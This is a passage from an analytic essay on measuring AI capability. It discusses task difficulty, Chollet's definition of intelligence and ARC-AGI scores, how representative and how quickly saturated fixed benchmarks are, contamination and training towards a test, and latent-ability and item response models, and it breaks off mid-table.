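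Human success rates are easier to compare across subjects, and they match what users mean by "easy". But they depend on who takes the test, and measuring them requires a lot of people. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each task and at least two solved it. That is enough people to show that the tasks are possible, but too few to measure precisely how hard each one is. Different things may also be hard for machines than for humans. Burden imagines a chess program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur. On a scale of human playing strength, losing to the amateur counts as failing an easy item, and Burden asks whether we should call such a program good at chess.

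Measuring difficulty by the time a person needs gives different tasks a common unit, and evaluators also use this time to track progress. But a long task isn't necessarily a difficult one. Copying out a thousand addresses is easier than solving many logic puzzles, though it takes longer. This measure also can't be applied to a puzzle that nobody finishes, because there is no completion time to record.

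The remaining way to measure difficulty is by the failure rate of other models, which anyone with a score matrix can calculate. Item response models, which estimate difficulty and ability together, are a more elaborate version of this approach. The difficulty scale then depends on which models are in the matrix. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that adding many copies of one unusual specialist could change the scale so much that ordinary systems would look unusual. The approach is also partly circular, because if "hard" means that most models fail, the average model's success rate must fall as difficulty rises, and the models will look fairly general as a group whatever they are like. This may be why six of the seven analyses that took difficulty from other agents' results gave a mean generality of 0.73 or more, compared with two of the six that used properties of the items. The analyses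 used different tests, though, so the difficulty scales may not be the only reason.

Human success rates seem the best of these measures of difficulty for judging whether a system is safe to rely on, because users will expect a system that handles hard work to handle what they find easy. Model failure rates are more useful for predicting the next model's results, as long as that model resembles the earlier ones.

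### Learning new tasks

Agent-characteristic curves, as used so far, describe what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that this is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can give a system skill at almost any task by writing the solution into the program or by supplying enough training data.

Chollet gives the example of a program that stores many situations from a video game, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the same action. With unlimited data, such a program could play any video game well, although it has almost no ability to deal with anything unfamiliar. A real case is OpenAI Five, which learned Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, though it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When the public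 got access, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Skill at chess is good evidence of a person's general ability because nobody is born knowing chess, and the player had to learn it. A machine may have reached the same skill by another route. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

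$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and $\omega_T$ is the value of solving it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. $P_T$ is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system contains before training. $E_{T,C}$ is experience, the relevant new information the system receives during training. $GD_{T,C}$ is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system must work out, given its initial state and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training. If that program also passes the test, the task has no generalisation difficulty and adds nothing to the score.

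For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task where $GD$ is 0.5, and both start with $P = 0.1$. The first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 0.9. Their ratios are $0.5/0.5 = 1$ and $0.5/1.0 = 0.5$, so the task adds twice as much to the first system's score. An average such as $E_G$ would rate the two systems equally.

Someone still has to choose the formula's tasks and their values, and Chollet says this choice is subjective. The formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity throughout, so it shares the practical problems of Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet's formula is better understood as a guide to designing tests.

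Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. Learning matters when nobody can list the future tasks in advance. Even then, a separate measure of learning need not replace $E_G$, since "learn this unfamiliar game in as few moves as possible" can be one of the tasks in $Q$.

### What the ARC-AGI tests isolate

Chollet designed ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The tasks use no language and assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as small numbers, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Every task has its own rule, and developers cannot see the tasks in a private set. Two people who tried the original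 private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

The score is the share of tasks solved, so it doesn't measure efficiency directly. Chollet also admitted that he had not measured the tasks' generalisation difficulty or shown that scores predict anything outside the test. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version.

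ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the definition. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions a system takes compared with people who are also new to the game. Reasoning and tool calls that do not affect the game are not counted. In Chollet's formula, the action count is a rough measure of $E$, and the unfamiliar games are meant to keep $P$ small.

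According to the report, a developer can also train a model to do well on tests like these by having it invent large numbers of similar puzzles, checking its solutions automatically and training it on the successful reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, believes something like this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. This suggests the training data contained plenty of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that raised the score.

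### Scores in late 2026

Leading models have now reached the top of all three versions. In March 2026 the best systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%. The table combines the best scores listed by ARC Prize with results on the foundation's standard setup, which come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best listed | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
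|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% | not reported |

Teams in the foundation's annual competition also progressed rapidly. Their best score on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

The gap between the last two columns comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The alternative preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of these two changes on GPT-5.6. The harness can also reverse a ranking, as GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Claude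 Fable 5.2 in the third column and behind it in the fourth. These scores therefore describe a model together with its harness, and a buyer needs to know which harness was used.

The best models are no longer less efficient than people on this test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions an earlier Astra model took on each level with the median among people who completed it. With its reasoning preserved, the model used fewer actions on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when the models won. Instead, once a model had worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

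By Chollet's definition, this is strong evidence of efficient learning within a game, but it covers only part of the formula. Anything the model had already learned from similar games in training would count as prior knowledge and lower its score, but the action count doesn't include it. The count also leaves out the cost of computation, about $19,000 for the model's best run.

Inkling 2 Small's results suggest that solving grid puzzles and learning an unfamiliar game are rather different skills, although a different harness might narrow the gap. The games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's success as proof of human-level general intelligence, and is working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

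## Whether a fixed set of tasks can stand for capability

Most evaluators do not draw fresh tasks from a weighting $Q$ each time. They choose a list of tasks, test every model on it, and keep using the list. Dhar and colleagues write the resulting score as

$$E_S(M) = F\big((f_M(t))_{t \in S}\big)$$

where $S$ is the chosen subset of the tasks of interest and $F$ is a rule, fixed in advance, for combining the scores into one number. $F$ is usually an average, but it could also be the median or the lowest score. Dhar and colleagues call $E_S(M)$ the "stability" of the model. The name is confusing, because the number measures how well the model does on $S$.

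An evaluator who tested the three invented models only on arithmetic and translation would rank A first, with an average of 0.90, although C has the highest average over all four tasks. A's average on the two tasks is correct, but the evaluator would be wrong to conclude from it that A is the most capable model.

That conclusion depends on three separate claims. The first is that $S$ represents the wider domain today, which is false here because coding and planning change the order. The second is that $S$ will still represent the domain once models and their uses have changed. The third is that $F$ is the right way to combine the scores. If $F$ took the lowest of the four scores instead of the average, B would get 0.55 and A would get 0.20, so they would no longer tie.

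### Representing a wider domain

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no finite dataset can capture general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. It has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The museum can't hold everything, and Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" have the same problem, which adding more tasks would not solve.

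They support this with the history of two influential benchmarks. The developers of GLUE, a set of English language tests, collected 30 suggestions from colleagues and narrowed them down mainly by practical criteria, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from a dictionary-like database of English built for another purpose. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and 1% from China. Neither group started from a theory of what understanding language or recognising objects involves.

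A finite set of tasks can be enough if it is sampled well. A few hundred tasks drawn independently from $Q$ would give a good estimate of a model's average, just as a pollster can estimate a country's opinions from a thousand people. The main problem is that, while the pollster knows which population to sample, there is no list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can draw a random sample from it. The argument is therefore strong against benchmarks of general ability and much weaker against a benchmark for a well-described job, such as transcribing calls to a bank. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for well-described jobs, and other methods, such as error analysis, for broader questions.

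Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured how much model rankings can depend on the choice of benchmarks. Wang took scores on 12 benchmarks for 295 models from a public leaderboard of open models and kept the 148 models with the highest average scores. In each of 500 trials, Wang split the benchmarks at random into two groups of six and ranked the models on each group. The top model differed between the two groups in 92.4% of the trials, and on average 2.83 of the top five models differed.

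Near-ties could explain almost all of this. If 12 equally good models filled the top 12 places in random order on each group of benchmarks, the winner would change in 91.7% of trials, and an average of 2.92 of the top five would change. Wang's other results also suggest that the top models were close. The leader was only 0.072 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up, while resampling the benchmarks typically moved a model's average by about 0.21. The six held-out benchmarks reversed the order of the top two models in 45.4% of trials, close to the 50% expected by chance. The 92% figure therefore shows that six benchmarks cannot identify the best of several closely matched models, but they may still separate good models from bad ones.

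A different comparison in the same paper is more worrying. Kendall's $\tau$ measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Between the six older benchmarks and the six newer ones, $\tau$ was only 0.25, which near-ties at the top cannot explain. The two sets agreed on about 62% of pairs.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how Wang selected the models. A model that did badly on one half of the benchmarks could get into the top 148 only by doing well on the other half, which makes the halves look less alike than they would across all models. The models are also older. Wang's geometric theory of what benchmarks miss is weaker evidence than the experiments, because it describes the same case as both the best and the worst for reliable rankings.

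Held-out tasks can also give almost the same ranking as published ones. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) built 240 tasks that test how well an AI agent works in a team. They published 160, kept 80 private, and ranked 25 configurations of 19 models on each set. About 93% of pairs of configurations were in the same order in both rankings ($\tau = 0.87$), and the two scores differed by 2.7 points on average.

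Even so, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on the public tasks, with 78.7 to GPT-6 Astra's 76.9, while GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the private ones, with 75.8 to 72.7. The margins of error were between 4 and 6.4 points, so neither lead is strong evidence that one model is better.

Both results are unsurprising given how the two studies differ. Wu and colleagues' public and private sets cover the same eight aspects of teamwork in the same proportions, while Wang's random groups could differ a good deal in subject. Wu and colleagues also compared models of very different quality, with overall scores from about 19% to 77%. Their result shows that a set of tasks can stand for more tasks of the same kinds. It is harder to establish whether it can stand for other kinds of task, and Wang's comparison of older and newer benchmarks suggests that it may often fail to.

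### The cost of a varied set

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks with more varied tasks give less stable rankings, meaning that irrelevant changes alter them more easily. This is a drawback of adding varied tasks to make a benchmark more representative.

They compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks vote and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, and others use only the order in which each task ranks the models. For the second kind, a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that works for every possible set of rankings can meet all of these conditions:

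- no single task always decides the result;
- if every task puts one model above another, so does the final ranking;
- the order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Zhang and Hardt give an example in which the last condition fails. Nine tasks rank models X, Y and Z, and a model earns a point each time it beats another model on a task. Then a fourth model, W, enters:

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
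|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Before W enters, X and Y tie with 10 points each and Z has 7. Afterwards Y has 19, X has 16 and Z has 9. (Zhang and Hardt's figure for X corresponds to 17 points, apparently a slip, but the order is the same.) Adding W puts Y ahead of X, although each task still ranks X, Y and Z in the same order as before.

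Averaging scores avoids this problem but has another. Suppose someone replaces 70% of the answers in the coding and planning keys with random ones. Every model then scores at chance level on those items, so the gaps between models shrink while their order on each task stays the same. This affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the two tasks less weight. In the invented table, C's combined lead over A on coding and planning falls from 0.85 to 0.255, which is less than A's combined lead of 0.30 on arithmetic and translation, so A moves into first place overall.

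Zhang and Hardt measured how far changes like these could reorder the models on 18 existing benchmarks, and how much the tasks in each benchmark disagreed about the ranking. The more the tasks disagreed, the more the ranking could change. The two extremes are a benchmark that repeats a single task, which has no disagreement and a perfectly stable ranking, and one whose tasks rank the models at random. None of the 18 benchmarks had a better trade-off between task diversity and stability than a straight line between these extremes.

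This pattern is empirical rather than proven, and it describes the worst changes Zhang and Hardt could find, which would rarely happen by accident. It is also a poor reason to prefer narrow benchmarks. An arithmetic test repeated ten times gives a steady ranking but no information about translation. If different models do best on different tasks, the overall ranking must depend on how the tasks are weighted, and evaluators can deal with this by publishing the separate scores.

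Publishing them also helps because the same score may be good enough for one task and too low for another. Raji and colleagues quote Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%.

### How long a benchmark lasts

A benchmark may represent its domain well and still stop being useful. It is saturated when the leading models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models are also too close to separate but still score well below the ceiling.

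They looked for benchmarks in 61 documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others that researchers often cite. After removing those with unclear scoring or too little data, and adding some to fill gaps, they had 60 text-only benchmarks. For each, they compared the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best score $s_5$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

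$SE$ is the estimated standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

High saturation was only slightly more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. The trend in the index with age was not statistically significant, although age had one of the more consistent effects in a regression that included other properties of the benchmarks. The figure for newer benchmarks is probably the more discouraging one for anyone who hopes to use a fixed set for years, because it means that many reach high saturation within two years.

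The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats noise. Akhtar and colleagues did not want very large benchmarks to look unsaturated just because of their size, so they calculated $SE$ as if a benchmark with $n$ questions had only $\sqrt{n}$. For a benchmark with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%, this gives an $SE$ of about 0.034 and an index of 0.70, just enough for high saturation. With the ordinary formula, the same gap is six standard errors and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

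The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the true ceiling, since it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnant rather than saturated. A safer conclusion is that the top five models were hard to tell apart on roughly half of the benchmarks, if one is cautious about small differences.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that help a benchmark last. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly an effect of the formula, because more questions mean a smaller $SE$. Benchmarks assembled by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, but the best scores on it are now close to the ceiling too.

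Scores can rise quickly even on a benchmark designed to be hard, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which tests reasoning across many academic disciplines. Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* reported a best score of 8% in January 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in November 2026. The tools may account for part of the rise, but nobody could have expected the exam to play the same role in evaluations for long.

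The exam has probably become more useful for comparing leading models in that time. A question separates two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. This can happen on at most 16% of the questions if both models score 8% or less, and on at most 2% if both score 99% or more. A fixed test is most informative when scores are between those extremes, and rapid progress shortens the time that models spend there.

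If some of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score less than 100%, so the room left above 74.2% depends on the quality of the questions. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam, have issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. That score and the 74.2% come from different models and different questions, so they do not show whether the refined version is harder.

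### Contamination and training towards a test

Scores on a fixed set can also rise without the same improvement elsewhere. One cause is contamination, when the benchmark's questions get into the training data, for example after someone posts them online. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a domain and has memorised the answers to 20% of the benchmark's questions. Its expected score is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$. The extra 8 percentage points will disappear on new questions, much as scores fell on the fresh version of GSM8K.

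Developers can raise a score without seeing any of the answers, for example by training many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 70%, and each takes a 500-question test with independent errors, the best of them will score about 74% on average. Real versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still biases the published score upward.

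Another way is to train on large numbers of problems that resemble the benchmark. This may make the model better at such problems, in which case the score accurately reflects its ability on them but is weaker evidence about other tasks. Before anyone trained for the benchmark, a good result suggested that the model would do well on related work too, but after such training the benchmark is no longer representative of that work. OpenAI found signs of this in SWE-bench Verified as well, where scores increasingly reflected how much training material a model had seen from the projects in the benchmark.

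Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, describes a process called circularity, in which researchers build systems to do well on a benchmark and can gradually come to understand the ability as whatever the benchmark tests. This goes further than Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise for it, but the target itself stays the same. The example is a proposal by Dupoux and colleagues for AI that learns on its own from the world. Kalaitzidis argues that the proposal's tests check only whether a system reaches a set level of performance, so a system without the intended kind of learning could pass them.

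Kalaitzidis offers an argument but no data, and circularity would be hard to demonstrate. Evaluators can detect contamination and over-training by trying new questions or related tasks, but showing that a whole field has redefined reasoning would require some other account of what reasoning is. People who care only about what a system can do may also be unpersuaded by the example, since they would accept any mechanism that worked on a wide enough range of tasks. A milder version of the claim has some historical support. Raji and colleagues note that the focus on chess in the 1960s drew AI researchers towards deep search through possible moves and away from other problems and methods.

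### The case for a common yardstick

Despite these problems, researchers had good reasons to adopt fixed test sets. In the 1980s Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted what became known as the Common Task Framework. Competitors received the same public training data and submitted their systems to a referee, who scored them all the same way. According to Raji and colleagues, the framework was partly a response to the criticism that attractive theories had been distracting the field from actual performance. It also let researchers in speech recognition and translation test an idea every hour instead of waiting for results twice a year.

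Before the US government's FERET programme began in 1993, few developers of face recognition systems reported results on a shared set of images, so there was no sound way to compare their methods.

Giving every model the same tasks also has a statistical advantage, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when the models are compared. With the values used earlier, if two models each got their own ten random tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.089, and a ten-point lead could easily be luck. A fixed set can therefore be good for comparing models even when it measures their capability poorly.

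Models may keep their ranking on a new test even when their scores change. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new images collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test came with slightly larger gains on the new one, so years of competition on one test set had not made its ranking meaningless. A later project, *ImageNot*, retrained well-known model designs on different categories and noisier images and again found the same order.

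In a more recent result of this kind, Wu and colleagues found that models scored 10.7 points lower on tasks adapted from existing benchmarks than on tasks based on real records, such as accident reports, yet the models' rankings on the two groups were almost identical ($\tau = 0.92$).

The same may not be true of every current benchmark. The ImageNet systems learned from a standard training set, so their developers had similar opportunities to prepare them. Developers of large language models choose their own training data and rarely disclose all of it. If one model was trained on many of the questions and another on none, contamination can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

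### Hidden and renewed test sets

The simplest protection is to keep the questions secret. Wu and colleagues do this with a third of their tasks, so they can compare a model's public and private scores to check whether the public tasks have become too familiar. Secrecy makes memorising the answers difficult, but developers can still train on similar problems or submit many versions and keep the best. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because only 4 of the 60 were private. Saturation is also not necessarily a sign that secrecy has failed, since models may saturate a private benchmark by mastering its tasks.

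An evaluator can also replace the questions regularly. Some benchmarks add newly written ones, and some rotate a hidden portion. Dynabench keeps collecting new examples to find ones that current models get wrong. All of these methods limit the time developers have to prepare for particular questions. But choosing questions because current models fail them over-represents those models' weaknesses, so a low score may be a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

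Renewing a task set also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 70% on last year's questions and its successor scores 65% on this year's, the questions may have become harder or the model may have become worse, and we can't tell which without putting both sets on one scale. Wang suggests keeping four benchmarks permanently and rotating the others. The four include GSM8K and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Wang chose them because they captured much of the variation among older open models. GSM8K would be an odd permanent choice today because of its record of contamination, so the core benchmarks also need replacing, though less often than the rest.

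An evaluator who renews the tasks no longer has to assume that one set will keep representing the domain. The procedure for choosing tasks stays fixed, but each new set must still represent the domain at the time of the test. This is easiest when tasks can be drawn from ordinary work in the domain. For example, a translation office could test each new model on a random sample of last month's documents, and the sample would change as the work did.

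## What it means to say that a latent ability lies behind the scores

A translation office that tests a model on last month's documents finds out how well the model translates them, but not why. The latent-ability assumption traces such results to an underlying property of the model. Dhar and colleagues write this property as $I(M)$, a list of $k$ numbers that describes model $M$. Each task $t$ has its own decoding function $g_t$, which turns those numbers into a score:

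$$f_M(t) = g_t(I(M))$$

The single number might be a general ability if $k = 1$, and there might be one number for language and one for mathematics if $k = 2$. An evaluator who accepts realism averages $g_t(I(M))$ over the tasks, using the weights in $Q$. If the equation holds, this average equals $E_G(M)$, so realism doesn't change a model's overall score and only adds a claim about where the score comes from.

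### A definition that excludes nothing

Dhar and colleagues put no limit on $k$ or on the shape of $g_t$, so their definition fits every possible table of scores. For example, we can number the three invented models A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, choose an arithmetic function that maps 1 to 0.90, 2 to 0.55 and 3 to 0.80, and choose the other functions in the same way. The equation then holds exactly with $k = 1$, even though the numbers only label the models.

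Testing more models on these four tasks could not contradict the claim, because every model's four scores can be packed into a single number. If evaluators record scores to two decimal places, and all scores are below 1, they can write the first decimal of each score and then the second decimal of each. A's number is 0.99220000 and C's is 0.87660050. The arithmetic function picks out the first and fifth decimals, the translation function picks out the second and sixth, and so on.

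This conflicts with one of Dhar and colleagues' own arguments. They imagine an engineer who builds a robot to play handball, badminton and polo and assumes that a latent "athletic intelligence" lies behind all three. They say that no finite $I(M)$ can capture the conflicting demands of the three sports, but by their definition one number is enough. Their claim may hold for some narrower kind of latent ability, but they would have to specify it.

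Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved a similar result for right-or-wrong answers. A hidden variable accounts for the correlations between answers if the answers become independent of one another once we know the variable's value. Suppes and Zanotti showed that, for any finite number of answers, such a variable exists whenever there is a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of answers. If the same models attempt every item, the frequencies of the answer patterns give a joint distribution.

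Suppes and Zanotti's proof gives each possible pattern of answers its own label and uses that label as the hidden variable. Four items, for example, have 16 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, so the label is a number from 1 to 16. Anyone who knows the label knows all four answers, so no correlation remains to be explained. Suppes and Zanotti call the variable artificial and say that this severely limits its scientific interest.

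### Restrictions that give the claim content

To say something that could be false, a believer in latent ability has to restrict what the ability can be like. Ellis and Sijtsma (2023), in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models*, set out the usual restrictions:

- **One dimension:** a single number describes each test-taker's ability.
- **Monotonicity:** the chance of success on an item never falls as ability rises.
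- **Conditional independence:** among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item says nothing about success on another.

A single ability that raises scores on every task could explain the scores of B and C, because C scores higher than B on every task. It can't also explain A's scores, because A would need more ability than C to beat it on arithmetic (0.90 to 0.80) and less ability than C to lose to it on coding (0.20 to 0.65).

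Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's 2026 textbook *AI Measurement Science*, calls the condition that A breaks "single cancellation", which requires a model that beats another on one item to do at least as well on every item. The chapter explains that this is easier to check for AI systems than for people, because an evaluator can give a model the same question hundreds of times and estimate its chance of answering correctly. A person usually sees a test question only once, so nobody observes that person's chance of getting it right. Chance can still reverse the order of two models' estimates, so a reversal is evidence against a single ability only if it is larger than the margin of error.

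Each restriction is much weaker on its own. Suppose we keep monotonicity but allow two abilities, and models A, B and C have the ability pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). Of any two models, each is ahead on one ability and behind on the other, so monotonicity never requires one to outscore the other, and any scores are possible. The same construction works for any number of models. The claim that "a few abilities" explain the scores therefore rules out no scores unless we also specify how the abilities combine, for example that each task depends on only one of them.

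For single right-or-wrong answers, the other two restrictions are just as necessary. Without monotonicity, Suppes and Zanotti's labels fit any data. Without conditional independence, we could say that all models have the same ability and let their answers correlate in any way.

### What the restrictions predict

Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, proved that the three restrictions together imply a property called conditional association, which evaluators can check without knowing any model's ability. Suppose a group of models is chosen by their results on some of the items, such as all those that got six out of ten history questions right. Within that group, models that do better on one set of the remaining items must not tend to do worse on another set. A reliable negative correlation between two such sets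 in any group shows that the three restrictions cannot all hold, whatever the exact shape of the curves.

Ellis and Sijtsma show that checking that no items correlate negatively with one another is not enough to establish that a single ability lies behind the scores. In one of their examples, five items depend on one ability and five on another, unrelated ability. Items from different halves then have a correlation of zero, and no correlation is negative. Checking that success on each item rises with the total score on the others doesn't detect the second ability either.

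Comparing models with similar total scores can reveal whether a test measures a second ability. If two models have the same total and one has more of the first ability, it probably has less of the second, so among such models, scores on items that test one ability correlate negatively with scores on items that test the other. Ellis and Sijtsma's test checks for this pattern, using weighted totals of the other items. A complete check of conditional association is impractical because even with 10,000 test-takers, most answer patterns never occur. AI evaluators have far fewer test-takers, and the leaderboard in Wang's study of benchmark choice had 295 models.

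Ellis and Junker (1997) proved a result in the other direction in *A characterization of monotone unidimensional latent variable models*. For an endless series of items, conditional association and one further condition are together equivalent to a useful model with a single ability that raises the chance of success on each item. The further condition is that any few items become independent as we take account of more and more of the others. The ability is then unique only in an ordinal sense, so the data can establish which of two AI models is more able, but not that one is twice as able as the other or that two gaps in ability are equal. Those claims require a more specific formula.

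### The common-factor model

One such formula is the common-factor model. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, write it as

$$X_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

$X_i$ is a model's score on test $i$, rescaled so that scores on each test have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The common factor $\eta$ is the latent ability, scaled the same way. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the score depends on $\eta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the score. In the usual version, $\varepsilon_i$ is unrelated to $\eta$ and to the corresponding terms for other tests.

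Two tests can then correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. If four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the first two correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.30, and the product of those correlations is 0.216. The other two ways of pairing the tests give the same product (0.45 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.40). Real scores could easily break this equality, so the model can fail.

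Even if a factor model fits the scores perfectly, the factor may not be a continuous ability. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) points out that a model with several types of people can produce the same correlations as one with continuous factors, provided it has one more type than there are factors. The "Big Five" personality factors could therefore be six types of person. Similarly, a single factor behind AI benchmark scores might be a continuous ability or a division of models into a strong type and a weak one.

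A good fit also doesn't show that the factor causes anything. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt distinguish the basic model, which is only the formula above, from a structural model. In the structural model, other variables affect the scores only through the factor, and the scores have no effects. This model also predicts that any influence must shift each score in proportion to its loading.

Suppose a mathematics test has a loading of 0.9 on the factor and a translation test has a loading of 0.5. If the structural model is true and extra training raises the mathematics score by 0.45 standard deviations, it must also raise the translation score by 0.25. If the translation score doesn't change, the structural model is false, however well it fits the correlations, though the factor might still be one cause among several. Under the structural model, score differences must also be proportional to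 the loadings when they are associated with a characteristic that causes nothing, such as the year an AI model was released.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to the link between scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a psychological questionnaire, and later risk of death. They found strong evidence against the idea that a single underlying "life satisfaction" accounted for this link. AI developers could run a better-controlled version of the test, because they can choose at random which copies of a model get the extra training.

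### Item response models

Scores on single items are usually right or wrong, which a straight-line formula describes badly. Item response models replace the line with a curve. According to *Item Response Theory* (2021), they are latent factor models designed for answers that fall into categories. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ gets an item right is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

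The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which the chance of success is one half. The slope $a$ determines how sharply the item separates models above that level from models below it. With ability 1, difficulty 0 and slope 1, the chance is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Doubling the slope to 2 raises it to about 0.88, while keeping the slope at 1 and lowering the ability to −1 reduces it to about 0.27.

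These numbers depend partly on convention. The formula in Birnbaum's *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968) includes an extra factor of 1.7, which would turn 0.73 into 0.85. Birnbaum also points out that we learn nothing about the world from one item's curve alone. We can choose any rising curve for the first item, and that choice defines the ability scale. Once the scale is set, the second item's curve is a matter of fact.

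The invented models show how this works. Treat each task as a single item that every model has attempted many times, and set B's ability at 0 and C's at 1. Their scores fix the slope and difficulty of each task, and we can then read off the ability that each of A's scores implies:

| Task | Slope | Difficulty | Ability implied by A's score |
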